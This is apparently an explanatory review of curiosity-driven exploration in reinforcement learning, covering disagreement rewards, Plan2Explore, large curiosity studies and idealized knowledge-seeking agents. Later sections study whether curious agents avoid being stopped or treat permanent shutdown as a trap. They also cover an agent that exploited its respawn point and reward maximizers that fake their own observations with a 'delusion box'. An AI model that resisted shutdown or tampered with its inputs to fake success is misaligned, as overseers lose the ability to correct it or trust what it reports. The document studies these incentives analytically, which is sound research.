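When the assumption of equal noise fails, disagreement can be a poor measure of how much the agent would learn. Suppose the models disagree equally in two rooms. In one room the noise has the same variance as their predictions, and in the other it has 100 times as much. The Gaussian bound on what the agent can learn from a visit is about 70 times higher in the quiet room, but the disagreement reward is the same in both. The agent will eventually leave the noisy room, but only after many more visits than the room is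 worth.

Sekar and colleagues reply that the reward still measures information gain about the average outcome. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* uses the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty, which extends to uneven noise, though plain disagreement performed about as well in its experiments. Caron and colleagues use networks that also predict how noisy each outcome will be. In a small example with plenty of data from one especially noisy region, total uncertainty peaked there while the estimated information gain stayed low.

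The models can also agree on a wrong prediction. Caron and colleagues prove that a Bayesian learner's information gain shrinks to zero as data accumulates, provided its prior does not rule out the true dynamics. An ensemble of five networks has no such guarantee. The networks share a design and most of their experience, so they can all make the same mistake, and the reward is then zero where the agent still has something to learn. Using more models should help. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) found that MAX beat the paper's own method with 16 or more models and fell well behind it with fewer. Both Pathak and colleagues and Sekar and colleagues used five.

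### Plan2Explore, step by step

Plan2Explore sees only colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and starts with a few episodes of random actions. It then repeats this cycle:

1. **Encode.** A network turns each image into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. **Learn a world model.** A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, keeps a compact state that summarizes what the agent has seen and done. It learns to predict how this state changes with each action. A decoder has to rebuild the image from the state, which forces the state to contain what the image shows.
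3. **Train the ensemble.** Five small networks take the state and an action and predict the embedding of the next image.
4. **Train the exploring policy in imagination.** Starting from states in the stored experience, the world model simulates what would follow from the policy's actions. The variance of the five predictions at each simulated step is the reward. A value network estimates the rewards to come at each state. The program follows the slope of the total back through the whole simulated run to improve the policy.
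5. **Act.** The policy controls the real agent for a while, and the program adds the new images and actions to the stored experience.

The simulation uses only compact states and generates no images, so the agent can practise on thousands of imagined runs for each real one. After the agent visits a place and trains on the data from it, the five networks make similar predictions there, and the policy in the next cycle goes elsewhere.

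Plan2Explore combines a world model that predicts what actions lead to, a score for how little the agent knows, and a planner that looks many steps ahead. The world model and planner are the same as in Dreamer, an agent that learns ordinary tasks from rewards, so only the score makes Plan2Explore curious. To give it a task later, Sekar and colleagues supply a reward function, label the stored experience with it, and train a new policy in the same world model.

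*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the method on DreamerV3, a newer version of Dreamer. An imagined run lasts 15 steps, but the value network extends the planner's horizon beyond that. With a discount factor of about 0.997, a reward 333 steps away still keeps about 37% of its value. The world model also predicts whether the episode will continue, and the planner gives later rewards less weight when it expects the episode to end. This weighting bears on whether such a planner has reasons to protect itself.

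### Expected and retrospective novelty

Suppose an agent in the row of ten rooms has been as far as room seven. A reward computed after the fact belongs to the step into room seven, so training sends the agent back there, although the room is no longer new. Plan2Explore can simulate the walk to room seven and compare the two actions available there. The five networks have not been trained on what follows "forward" from that room, so their predictions disagree, and the policy learns to walk to room seven and go forward. The world model only has to simulate the route as far as room seven, so it doesn't need to predict what room eight looks like.

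Sekar and colleagues tested this with an agent called Retrospective Disagreement. It uses the same ensemble but plans only one step ahead, so it cannot aim for anything more than a step beyond its past experience. They compared the agents on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as running or balancing, each scored up to about 1,000. Every agent except Dreamer explored for 3.5 million steps without rewards, then received a task and trained a policy in its world model, with no further practice in the environment. Dreamer received the task's rewards for all 3.5 million steps.

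| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction error | One-step disagreement | Random | Dreamer, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 784 | 496 | 9 | 1 | 889 |
| Hopper hop | 433 | 390 | 41 | 12 | 337 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 793 | 57 | 1 | 17 | 829 |
| Walker walk | 911 | 889 | 539 | 766 | 966 |
| Quadruped walk | 183 | 368 | not run | 130 | 921 |
| Average of 8 tasks | 637 | 442 | 227 | 218 | 702 |
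| Average of all 20 | 564 | 489 | not run | 342 | 695 |

On the eight tasks where Sekar and colleagues ran every method, the one-step agent did hardly better than random actions. They take this as support for seeking expected novelty, but the one-step agent differs from Plan2Explore mainly in how far ahead it plans. The prediction-error agent in the table can compute its reward only after seeing the outcome, yet it learns to predict that reward and plans many steps towards it. It scored almost twice as high as the one-step agent, so planning many steps ahead probably matters more than computing novelty in advance.

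### Twenty tasks without practice

Over all 20 tasks, Plan2Explore reached 81% of the average score of Dreamer, which had seen rewards. Random exploration reached 49%, so an agent can learn much of what these tasks need from almost any data. Plan2Explore closed about 63% of the gap between random exploration and Dreamer, and exploration driven by prediction error closed about 42%.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer on hopper hop, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward. It reached only a fifth of Dreamer's score on a task where a four-legged robot has to walk, and less than a sixth on the harder version of a reaching task. Prediction error did better than Plan2Explore on eight of the 20 tasks, and random exploration did better on four, including all three in which a robot finger turns an object. Sekar and colleagues ran each experiment three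 times. They describe their agent as almost matching the one with rewards, which is true of some tasks but generous for the full set.

A little training with rewards narrowed the difference. After one million steps without rewards and 150,000 with them, Plan2Explore averaged 644 on eight tasks. Dreamer, with rewards for all 1.15 million steps, averaged 700, and an agent that had explored at random averaged 155.

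In another experiment with the simulated cheetah, a Dreamer agent collected data only while learning to run forward. Sekar and colleagues then tested it and Plan2Explore on running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward, again with no further practice. Dreamer did about as badly as random exploration on all three, even running backward, which uses the same body on the same ground. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks, including running forward, and beat Dreamer on the three new ones.

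Dreamer collected a narrow range of experience because its reward was for a single task. Once it could make the cheetah run well, it had no incentive to find out what happens when the cheetah falls on its back. An agent rewarded for disagreement among its models does have that incentive, and the resulting model is useful for tasks nobody had in mind when the agent collected the data.

### Paying twice for the same ignorance

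Plan2Explore scores every imagined step separately. If the five networks disagree about one doorway, an imagined run that crosses it ten times earns the full reward ten times, although the agent would learn little more after the first crossing. VIME similarly overcounts repeated experience within a batch.

*CIG* removes the repetition by subtracting whatever the earlier steps of the same run already explain:

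reward = log(disagreement + noise − part explained by earlier steps)

Suppose the disagreement at a step is 1 and the noise is 0.1. The quantity in brackets is 1.1 for the first crossing. If the networks disagree in exactly the same way on the second crossing, it falls to 1.1 − 1/1.1 = 0.19, close to the minimum of 0.1 set by the noise. If they disagree about something unrelated, it stays at 1.1. Plan2Explore would give a reward of 1 for every crossing.

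*CIG* compares its reward with Plan2Explore's in the same agent on twelve tasks, with five runs each. In a row of rooms joined by doors, the agent completed about ten times as many episodes with *CIG*'s reward as with Plan2Explore's. On a task with few configurations to discover, Plan2Explore found them all first, so correcting for repetition did not help there. In one maze, a method that spreads visits over as many different states as possible completed about twice as many episodes as *CIG*.

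That method failed when random observations that depended on the agent's actions were added. On all three grid-world tasks with this noise, RND, inverse-dynamics curiosity and the other rivals almost never succeeded, and only the two ensemble-based rewards kept working. On a noisy maze for the four-legged robot, however, Plan2Explore's coverage also fell, while *CIG* kept nearly all of its coverage. Disagreement resists noise better than most rewards, but in practice noise can still reduce its performance.

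### World models from intrinsic motivation

*Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) still computes rewards after the agent acts. It rewards simulated robot arms for two errors, a vision network's error in reconstructing each image and a world model's error in predicting the next one. The agent never plans in the world model, which only supplies a reward. Adding the prediction error led the arms to push objects further and cut the vision network's error by 6.8% compared with the reconstruction reward alone.

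Raw prediction error also favoured large, jerky movements, because they change the image more and are harder to predict. Zarifis and colleagues therefore compared each error with the error that a second network predicted for that situation, much as Learning Progress Monitoring does. The movements became smoother, and the vision network's error was 14.5% lower than with the image reward alone.

Keller and colleagues made the widest comparison so far, testing 24 intrinsic rewards with the Plan2Explore method. Nine are based on curiosity. The others reward visiting a wide range of states, or behaving in ways whose results can be reliably told apart. The curiosity rewards did best as a group. On the 25 control tasks, when agents received readings from the body instead of images, many of the methods matched an agent trained on the task's reward, and disagreement was among the best.

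Keller and colleagues then used Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools such as a stone pickaxe. After five million steps of exploring from images, the best method scored 51% as high as the agent trained with rewards. Plain prediction error did especially well, and many of the rewards outside the curiosity family did no better than random exploration. They suggest that the game is harder because progress depends on long chains of steps and because the world model does not reliably retain information from much earlier in the game.

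When agents could practise a task after exploring, the Never Give Up reward came first on Craftax. It multiplies RND's novelty score by a measure of how new a state is within the current episode. After 500,000 steps of practice, its agent scored 15.8, while an agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

In a comparison by Keller and colleagues, simple disagreement did slightly better than MAX and much better than *CIG*, both of which are more complex. Averaged over nine combinations of task and world model, exploring with disagreement raised the score after practice by 19.8% of what a reward-trained agent achieves. MAX raised it by 18.0% and *CIG* by 10.7%. The more complex reward usually won in the experiments behind *CIG*, but those counted successes and coverage during exploration, whereas Keller and colleagues measured how well the agent did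 a task afterwards. Keller and colleagues also warn that their versions of the methods differ in features and settings, so the ranking does not show that complexity itself is harmful.

Agents explored a simulated kitchen for a million steps, then attempted six tasks without practice. The RND agent always opened the microwave, but no agent trained with an intrinsic reward could open the hinged cabinet.

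They also found that training longer in imagination can hurt later learning. On a simulated two-legged walker, a new task policy performed better the longer it trained inside the unchanged world model, both on its first attempt and after real practice. On Craftax, increasing training from 50,000 to 500,000 updates brought no further improvement on the first attempt and made the agent significantly worse at learning from real experience afterwards. Keller and colleagues suspect that the world model simulates familiar situations accurately but simulates those needed for further progress inaccurately, so longer training commits the policy more strongly to what the agent already knows.

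## How agents behave when curiosity is their only reward

Most of the experiments so far judged a curiosity reward by how much it helped with a task. Training an agent on curiosity alone gives better evidence of whether a reward for learning makes an agent in the worrying sense. The signs to look for are those from the row of ten rooms: persisting through steps that earn nothing, changing the environment to make later reward possible, and avoiding being stopped. Curious agents have done things resembling all three, but most cases have a simpler explanation.

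### Fifty-four environments

The widest test is a 2018 study by Burda and colleagues, which covers 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks, and the 3D maze with and without a TV. Outside the mazes, the agents trained on prediction error alone, without receiving the score or any signal that a game had ended. The experimenters recorded the score only to measure what the agents had learned to do.

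The curious agent outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features, though for most of training the figures were closer to 71% and 67%. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agent's scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself.

In Super Mario Bros., the curious agent that Pathak and colleagues trained in 2017 never got past a pit in the first level. An agent with the same kind of reward passed several levels after about 100 times as much training with a different learning algorithm. When it trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once instead of 128, it reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and beat bosses. Each update then used 16 times as much play, so part of the gain probably comes from more experience.

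In two-player Pong, a single network controlled both paddles, and neither side was rewarded for winning. The rallies got longer until they reached a step limit in the emulator, the program that imitates the old console. The background then started changing colour at random, and the game stopped responding to the paddles. A screen like that is a noisy TV, but long rallies would have reached the limit whether or not the random colours attracted the agent. In the ordinary game against the computer, the score levelled off while the games kept getting longer. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent was maximizing bounces instead of points.

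The two robot tasks gave similar results. An agent controlling a paddle learned to intercept and hit two balls, and a four-legged robot developed something like walking. The walking was harder to measure because the usual score counts progress along a track, and a curious robot can go in any direction.

The curious agent did worse than random play in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, and in some games it seemed to lower the score. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score may have little to do with exploring, or that the agent may explore badly.

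*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* attributes the agents' successes to how games are designed. Designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so in many games a player who looks for novelty will also score. In Breakout, for example, the player hits a ball into a wall of bricks, which disappear and give points. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, so the agent collects points as a by-product. When an agent clears a level because the designer put new scenery behind every obstacle, its success reflects the game's design as much as the agent's ability.

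### Skills that come and go

In a plain room, no designer has arranged a series of novelties for a robot to find. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained two simulated robots for 100,000 episodes each, with prediction error as the only reward. One was an arm with two cubes in a bin with sloping walls, and the other was a small humanoid with 20 joints. Both received readings of positions and movements instead of images. The table shows what each robot did in one example run.

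| Episodes | Arm with two cubes | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First few thousand | Pushes both cubes around, then up the sloping walls | Learns to stay upright |
| About 15,000 | Prefers the red cube and lifts it for long periods | Stumbles forwards and backwards |
| 25,000 to 30,000 | Picks a cube up without help from the walls | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| 40,000 to 55,000 | Takes cubes out of its workspace and carries them over long distances | Balances on one foot, learns to sit down, then goes back to walking, with quick turns and backward leaps |
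| 70,000 to 80,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners, then tries to move both at once | Returns to balancing and adds knee bends |

The agents had no specific reward for lifting or sitting. Groth and colleagues suggest that lifting a cube kept earning the arm curiosity reward because it added a new quantity to mispredict, the cube's height.

Further training on curiosity erased most of these skills, as it had for the agent playing Super Mario Bros. Agents also lost skills in Montezuma's Revenge when Burda and colleagues trained them with RND as the only reward. Those agents scored best while they were interacting with certain objects, and they stopped interacting with them when it became repetitive.

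Groth and colleagues worked around the forgetting by saving a copy of the arm's policy every 100 episodes. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it use five of the saved copies. Copies from episodes 10,000 to 30,000 sped up learning about as much as rewards people had designed for that purpose.

This forgetting matters for agency because a curious agent that has lost interest in a cube has no reason to protect it or keep it in any particular position. But it always has something else to pursue, so it may keep needing the same general things, such as time and a working body.

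### Persistence

The closest thing to a test of persistence is an experiment in which Burda and colleagues trained RND agents to play Montezuma's Revenge on novelty alone, without the game score. They compared two ways of adding up future reward, one that stopped at "game over" and one that continued past it. Agents trained the second way found more rooms and also scored more points, although points were not part of their reward. Burda and colleagues report that the novelty-only agents consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and that one run found 21.

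That run used a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99. In four of the five runs with this setting, the agent's best score was 6,700. This is higher than the average human's score, but the comparison is between an agent's best game and a person's typical one.

This resembles the behaviour described for the row of rooms. Death sends the agent back to the start, and it has to cross rooms it already knows to reach one it has never seen. But RND's reward fades gradually, so the agent may still get some reward in the rooms along the way. Burda and colleagues describe these short-lived rewards as stepping-stones to new states nearby. An agent that moves from one to the next may only be following the nearest reward.

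The evidence about long horizons is mixed too. With the higher discount factor, the agent found more rooms when trained without the game score but performed worse when trained with it. Burda and colleagues point out this conflict and describe the gain without the score as not significant. Plan2Explore provides better evidence that curious agents can look beyond the next reward, because a version that planned only one step ahead did hardly better than random actions.

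Mohamed and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching states whose futures they find hard to predict. They placed a simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze and gave it no task. It learned to get out by jumping over the wall, which none of the rival methods discovered. The jump takes a series of coordinated movements, so it looks like effort towards a distant result. But the jump itself may also have earned reward, because one version of the reward was based on the torso's position, including its height. The humanoid's results also varied a lot between runs.

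Unlike RND and the reward of Pathak and colleagues, their reward does not fade to zero as the agent covers the states it can reach. In a simplified analysis, they found no easily reached point at which the agent's behaviour would settle. Such an agent always has a reason to keep moving, but only because its reward no longer measures how much is left to learn. Information gain over a finite list of hypotheses, by contrast, eventually runs out.

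### Using the environment

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent needs keys to open some of the doors to new rooms. RND agents trained without the game score picked up keys and opened these doors, so they used an object in one place to make reward possible in another. Early in training, though, a key is new and earns a reward itself, so an agent may take it for that reason and learn by accident that it opens a door. Picking up a familiar key would be better evidence that the agent does so to open a door. The run that found 21 rooms probably did this many times, since every new game puts the agent back at the start. But even with the game score as a second reward, RND agents rarely saved a key for a later door.

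In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, a simulated robot arm plays with blocks on a large flat surface. At every step, the agent, called CEE-US, uses an ensemble of models to simulate many action sequences and picks one where the models disagree most. It repeatedly moved a block after about 16,000 steps, picked blocks up after about 60,000, and after about 100,000 was often throwing them, flipping them and moving several at once. Agents that trained a policy on RND, disagreement or the reward of Pathak and colleagues rarely touched a block even after 600,000 steps.

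Afterwards, the experimenters gave CEE-US tasks and let it plan with the model it had learned, without further training. It could stack blocks, throw them to a target and flip them. The play was useful, but that does not mean the agent moved blocks in order to achieve anything. Moving them earned reward because they were the part of the world its models could not yet predict. In the row of rooms, this would be like fetching the wedge out of interest in the wedge itself.

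Part of the agent's interest in objects also came from the design of the models in CEE-US, which treat the world as a set of separate objects that affect one another. In a simpler world, where a ball slides around and pushes four objects, these models were most uncertain around the objects after 25 rounds of training. Ordinary networks took more than 100 rounds to produce useful estimates of uncertainty, and they were also uncertain about the walls. An agent using ordinary networks needed about ten times as much experience to reach the same level of interaction with objects. What an agent is curious about therefore depends on its model, so two agents with the same reward can behave very differently.

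The arm in the experiment by Groth and colleagues came closer to using its surroundings as a means to an end, because it pushed cubes up the sloping walls of the bin, which made them easier to pick up. But pushing already earned reward at that stage, and the arm later lifted cubes without the walls. It most likely discovered that the slope helped while it was pushing cubes.

In Craftax, the survival game that Keller and colleagues used, goals depend on longer sequences of earlier steps. With no task reward, Mohamed and colleagues' agent unlocked more achievements there than agents trained with RND, with Pathak and colleagues' reward, or with a bonus based on visit counts. A similar method, which rewards distance in time from the states already seen in the episode, did much worse on the closely related game Crafter. Mohamed and colleagues speculate that their reward does better because it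 depends on how many different futures a state leads to, while the other method's reward depends on where the agent has been.

A forward-looking reward could favour getting tools before they are useful, because a pickaxe lets an agent reach futures it otherwise couldn't. For this question, that would be the most interesting explanation of why the agent makes tools, but it is only a guess. The score adds up how often the agent unlocks each achievement, which doesn't show why it made a tool.

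The clearest example of building something in order to reach something else comes from agents with no curiosity reward. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected a coding assistant, Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They ran 13 copies for 30 hours each with no task. The island and the assistant's session reset every hour, but the agent kept its written notes.

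In one run, the agent carried the rock up a hill to get to a higher peak, climbed onto the rock, jumped and fell short. It went down for a cube, threw it on top of the rock, added another, and tried again from the taller stack. It then noticed that throwing the rock produced extra cubes, tested this several times, and wrote that the discovery changed what could be built. Eight of the 13 agents reached the highest point of the island. On four tasks with a measurable result, such as building a tall tower, agents that had spent 30 hours on the island generally beat newcomers. When the experimenters deleted the agent's notes on a technique, it got worse at the task that needed the technique.

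These agents showed stronger persistence and tool use than any agent trained on curiosity, but a reward for learning did not produce this behavior. A file in each agent's workspace described the agent as curious and easily bored. The language model had learned from human writing what a curious person might do on an island. Whenever an agent stopped, a program prompted it to continue, which explains at least some of the persistence. Some agents answered with a single dot and did nothing for a while, which they often described in their transcripts as resting.

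### Avoiding being stopped

Many curious agents learn to avoid dying in their games. Whether this is a small version of avoiding shutdown depends on how the experimenters handle the end of a game.

A constant reward can be enough to make an agent stay alive, as VIME's bonus can. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that lives forever has a return of 100, while one about to die has almost nothing left if the return stops at death. Burda and colleagues note that this reward is enough for a high score in Breakout, where playing longer means scoring more. With a constant negative reward, the agent would try to end the game as quickly as possible.

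They therefore let the return continue across deaths in their large-scale study. An agent with the constant reward would then get 100 whether it died or not. Death becomes "just another transition", which the agent should avoid only if it is boring. The curious agents still avoided it, because a new game starts in a place they have seen many times and can already predict. In Breakout, for example, the full, regular wall of bricks returns when the agent loses all its lives.

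Death matters more to such an agent the farther it sends the agent back. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step at the edge of what it knows and 0.01 per step on familiar ground. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the edge forever gives a total discounted reward of 50. If the agent dies and needs 100 steps on familiar ground to get back, it loses about 31 of the 50. If it needs only 5 steps, it loses about 2.4. The agent therefore avoids death because dying returns it to familiar ground, and it would have little reason to avoid death if it could restart somewhere interesting.

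A curious agent can even be rewarded for dying. In one recorded episode of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent crossed 17 rooms, and its RND reward rose sharply when it lost a life, as it did when it narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up something new. The agent that jumped back and forth over a moving skull also stepped on and off disappearing bridges, and similar behaviour appeared in Pitfall!. An agent that valued staying alive would avoid these places. But this agent was also training on the game score, so curiosity was not its only reward. By the time it behaved this way, it had little score left to lose by dying, and its novelty reward carried on into the next game.

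The humanoid trained by Groth and colleagues had a stronger reason to avoid the end of an episode. An episode lasted 200 steps but ended early if the robot's hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. The reward could not be negative, so a robot that fell over lost whatever it would have earned in the remaining steps. It spent about the first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. Later it learned to catch itself when it fell backwards, and then to sit down without exceeding the tilt limit. Groth and colleagues explain the balancing by the combination of early endings and positive reward, and almost any positive reward would create the same pressure. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn where a cutoff lies, but it provides little evidence about whether curiosity makes an agent want to avoid one.

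Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared curiosity with a reward for control. Each agent starts in the corner of a grid and has to leave through a gap between walls and lava. Touching the lava ends the episode. Beyond the gap, a shortcut crosses ice, where moves randomly go astray, and a longer route avoids it. The study rewarded one agent for information gain about how the world responds to its moves, and another for empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next.

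Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's action can carry about the next state. In Belikov's example, an agent in the middle of a grid can move in four directions, each leading to a different cell, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a dead end, it can only move out or stay, so its empowerment is 1 bit. On ice, empowerment is lower because the agent's action has less control over where it ends up. A dead agent has an empowerment of zero.

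Over 10,000 steps, the agent seeking information discovered the most states but died often, because it kept trying to learn exactly how the ice behaved and slid into the lava. The agent seeking empowerment, a reward for control, stayed where it started and never died. When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards together, the reward for control made the agent careful. It explored most of the grid, kept away from places it had learned it could not control, and discovered more states per death than any other agent.

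They repeated the comparison with agents that learn a world model from images, and the advantage of combining the rewards was smaller. In a further test, with walls that moved at random, the information-seeking agent fixated on the walls and rarely reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues say that information gain often fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. This happens because their formula for these agents measures how much each image changes the agent's belief about the current state of the world, rather than about its rules. Every random event then counts as information, as with Belikov's endlessly thrown die.

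Even the simpler version, which did measure learning about the rules, does not show whether curiosity leads an agent to avoid being stopped. When the agent fell into lava, a new episode began and it kept everything it had learned, so dying only meant some extra walking. In the game and humanoid experiments, every ending was also followed by another attempt. None of these experiments included a stop that would end the agent's learning.

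If an ending only restarts an agent, the agent may use it to reach a goal. On the island that Cloos and colleagues built, one agent was trying to wear the ring but could not place it around its own body. It put the ring where the agent always reappeared after a fall, then walked off the edge of the island so that it would reappear inside the ring.

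## Ideal knowledge-seeking agents

Limited training, small models and restarts after death all affected the agents in the last section, which made their behaviour hard to explain. A knowledge-seeking agent has none of these complications. It is an idealized Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power, and its only utility is what it learns about which world it is in. Nobody can build one, but proofs about it show which behaviour a pure goal of learning favours.

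### From AIXI to the knowledge-seeker

The agent starts with a list of possible worlds. A world is a rule, usually a computer program, that gives the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations. The agent gives each world ν (nu) a weight w(ν), its probability of being the real one, and forecasts the next observation e by averaging over all the worlds:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e)

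Here ν(e) is the probability of e in world ν, and the average forecast ξ (xi) is the Bayesian mixture. After seeing e, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each world's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). If e had probability zero in a world, that world's weight becomes zero and stays zero.

The agent simulates everything that might follow each action, assuming it will also act as well as possible later, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Because it simulates changes to its own beliefs, it can predict that a second look at the same thing will teach it less. Plan2Explore doesn't account for this because it scores each imagined step separately.

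AIXI, the idealized reward maximizer proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works the same way. Its list contains every world that a computer could simulate, and a world whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so ten extra bits cut the weight about a thousandfold. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter note in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) that knowledge-seekers in their software differ from the Bayesian reward maximizer only in the utility function. AIXI's utility is a reward that arrives with each observation, while a knowledge-seeker calculates its utility from its own beliefs.

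Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed knowledge-seeking agents because he saw two faults in AIXI. AIXI needs a "teacher" to define its rewards, so it is not fully autonomous, and it can settle on suboptimal behaviour. He described his agent as "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Solomonoff induction is an ideal method for predicting a sequence from all the programs that could have produced it, but it never acts. Orseau proved that, for a certain class of horizons, his agent's exploration eventually becomes optimal.

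A reward maximizer can stop learning too early. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or never gives a reward, which has a prior probability of 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should press the second button at the start, because the average reward per step is then at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always pressing the first. If the agent presses the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Another press would bring the average to at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the button would have given rewards from step 101 onwards. A knowledge-seeker would keep pressing the second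 button, because it can learn nothing from the first.

### Three ways to score knowledge

Researchers have defined three main utilities for a knowledge-seeker:

- **Shannon:** −log₂ ξ(e), the agent's surprise at what it sees.
- **Square:** −ξ(e), which also gives more for less probable observations but never rises above zero.
- **Kullback-Leibler:** the information gain.

The table gives the average utility of one observation in three situations.

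| What the agent observes | Shannon | Square | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar wall | 0 bits | −1 | 0 bits |
| What is behind a new door, with two equally likely possibilities | 1 bit | −0.5 | 1 bit |
| A screen that shows one of 1,024 symbols at random, by a known rule | 10 bits | −0.001 | 0 bits |

If every world on the list is deterministic, an agent always has something to learn from a surprising observation, and all three utilities lead it to explore. If the list includes worlds with randomness, the Shannon and Square agents prefer the screen to the door.

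Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small approximations of these agents and put them in a 10-by-10 grid. Next to the starting point was a tile that produced random observations from a large set. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, while the Kullback-Leibler agent ignored it and explored normally. The Shannon and Square agents had the noisy-TV problem even though they kept exact Bayesian beliefs, so better modelling doesn't solve it.

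Aslanides also ran the agents without the noisy tile. The grid contained a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time the agent stood on it, and each agent had 200 steps. In one version, the agent considered possible worlds that differed only in the dispenser's location. In the other, it had separate beliefs about each tile. The table shows the share of reachable tiles each agent visited, averaged over 50 runs.

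| Agent | Only the dispenser's place unknown | Every tile unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 77% | 99% |
| Square | 66% | 87% |
| Shannon | 66% | 73% |

The Kullback-Leibler agent's 77% does not mean that it explored badly. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn about the possibilities in its list of worlds. Every action then had zero utility, so it chose among them at random. An ideal knowledge-seeker that fully understands its world has no preference about what happens next, including whether it keeps running.

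### What the Kullback-Leibler agent can be relied on to do

In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) extended the knowledge-seeker to worlds with randomness by giving it the Kullback-Leibler utility. They showed that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, does not treat noise as information, and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

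**Actions it does not take.** AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but it may stay wrong about a button that it never presses. For the knowledge-seeker, the information that a plan is expected to bring equals a weighted average of how far each world's forecast for that plan is from the mixture's. The real world, μ (mu), is one of the terms in that average, so

w(μ) × KL(μ ‖ ξ) ≤ expected gain from the plan ≤ expected gain from the best plan

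If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so the expected gain from the best plan falls to zero. The weight the agent gives the real world does not fall to zero, so its forecast error must fall to zero for every plan it could follow. If the real world has a weight of 0.2 and the best plan is expected to bring 0.01 bits, the forecast for any plan is off by at most 0.05 bits. Cohen and colleagues used the same reasoning for their 2019 agent, which pursues rewards but explores like a knowledge-seeker.

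The argument requires the real world to be among the possible worlds the agent considers. It also covers only plans still open to the agent, within its horizon. Aslanides gives the example of a world where emeralds are green but turn blue after next Tuesday. No experiment before Tuesday can rule out that world, so the agent may predict well without ever knowing which world it is in.

**Noise.** If every world on the agent's list gives the same probabilities for a screen of static, then ν(e) equals ξ(e) whatever appears, and the agent's weights on those worlds don't change. If the agent doesn't know how often each symbol comes up, it watches only until the information gain fades, as with the coin of unknown bias. An ideal knowledge-seeker with AIXI's list of worlds would find the rule behind a pseudorandom number generator, unlike a small network, so it has a reason to keep watching one until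 it does.

**Traps.** A trap is a situation that the agent cannot leave. An agent can learn nothing in a sealed, empty cell, so if it is sure that an action leads there, it gains no information by taking that action and loses the chance to learn elsewhere. Being switched off permanently would be a trap in this sense.

The case is different when the agent is unsure. Suppose room three of the ten has a trapdoor, and the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it drops into a sealed cell and a 10% chance that it is a harmless passage to room four. Jumping would show the agent where the trapdoor leads, which gives it 0.47 bits of information on average. If the other rooms still hold 5 bits, jumping first yields an average of 0.97 bits, because the agent has only a 10% chance of still being able to collect the 5. Exploring the rooms first and then jumping yields 5.47 bits, so the agent leaves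 the trapdoor until last.

But with discounting, the agent does eventually jump unless it can settle the question another way. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay reduces the value of the 0.47 bits by 1%. Once the agent learns less than about 0.005 bits per step from the rest of the world, jumping is better. The result on untaken actions also supports this, because an agent that never jumped and never found out would stay uncertain about an available action. An ideal knowledge-seeker therefore has a reason to avoid traps only while it has enough left to learn outside them.

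### The delusion box

An agent that can change its own inputs may be able to fake success. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using an imaginary device, the delusion box, which stands between the world and the agent's senses. At every step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also gives the box a program, which can pass the real observation through or replace it. They compared four ideal agents.

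The reward maximizer programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step. It does this, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box existing, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. An agent whose goal is to reach a certain observation makes the box display that observation, and an agent that earns utility for correct predictions makes the box produce an easily predicted sequence. Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeker does not use the box constantly.

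A knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from a box that replaces its observations with the output of a program it wrote, once it knows how the box works. Every world it still considers possible then implies the same output, so seeing that output rules none of them out. If 1,024 worlds remain, a faked observation leaves all 1,024, while a real observation consistent with half of them leaves 512. Faking observations also blocks the real ones, so the agent misses information it could have gained.

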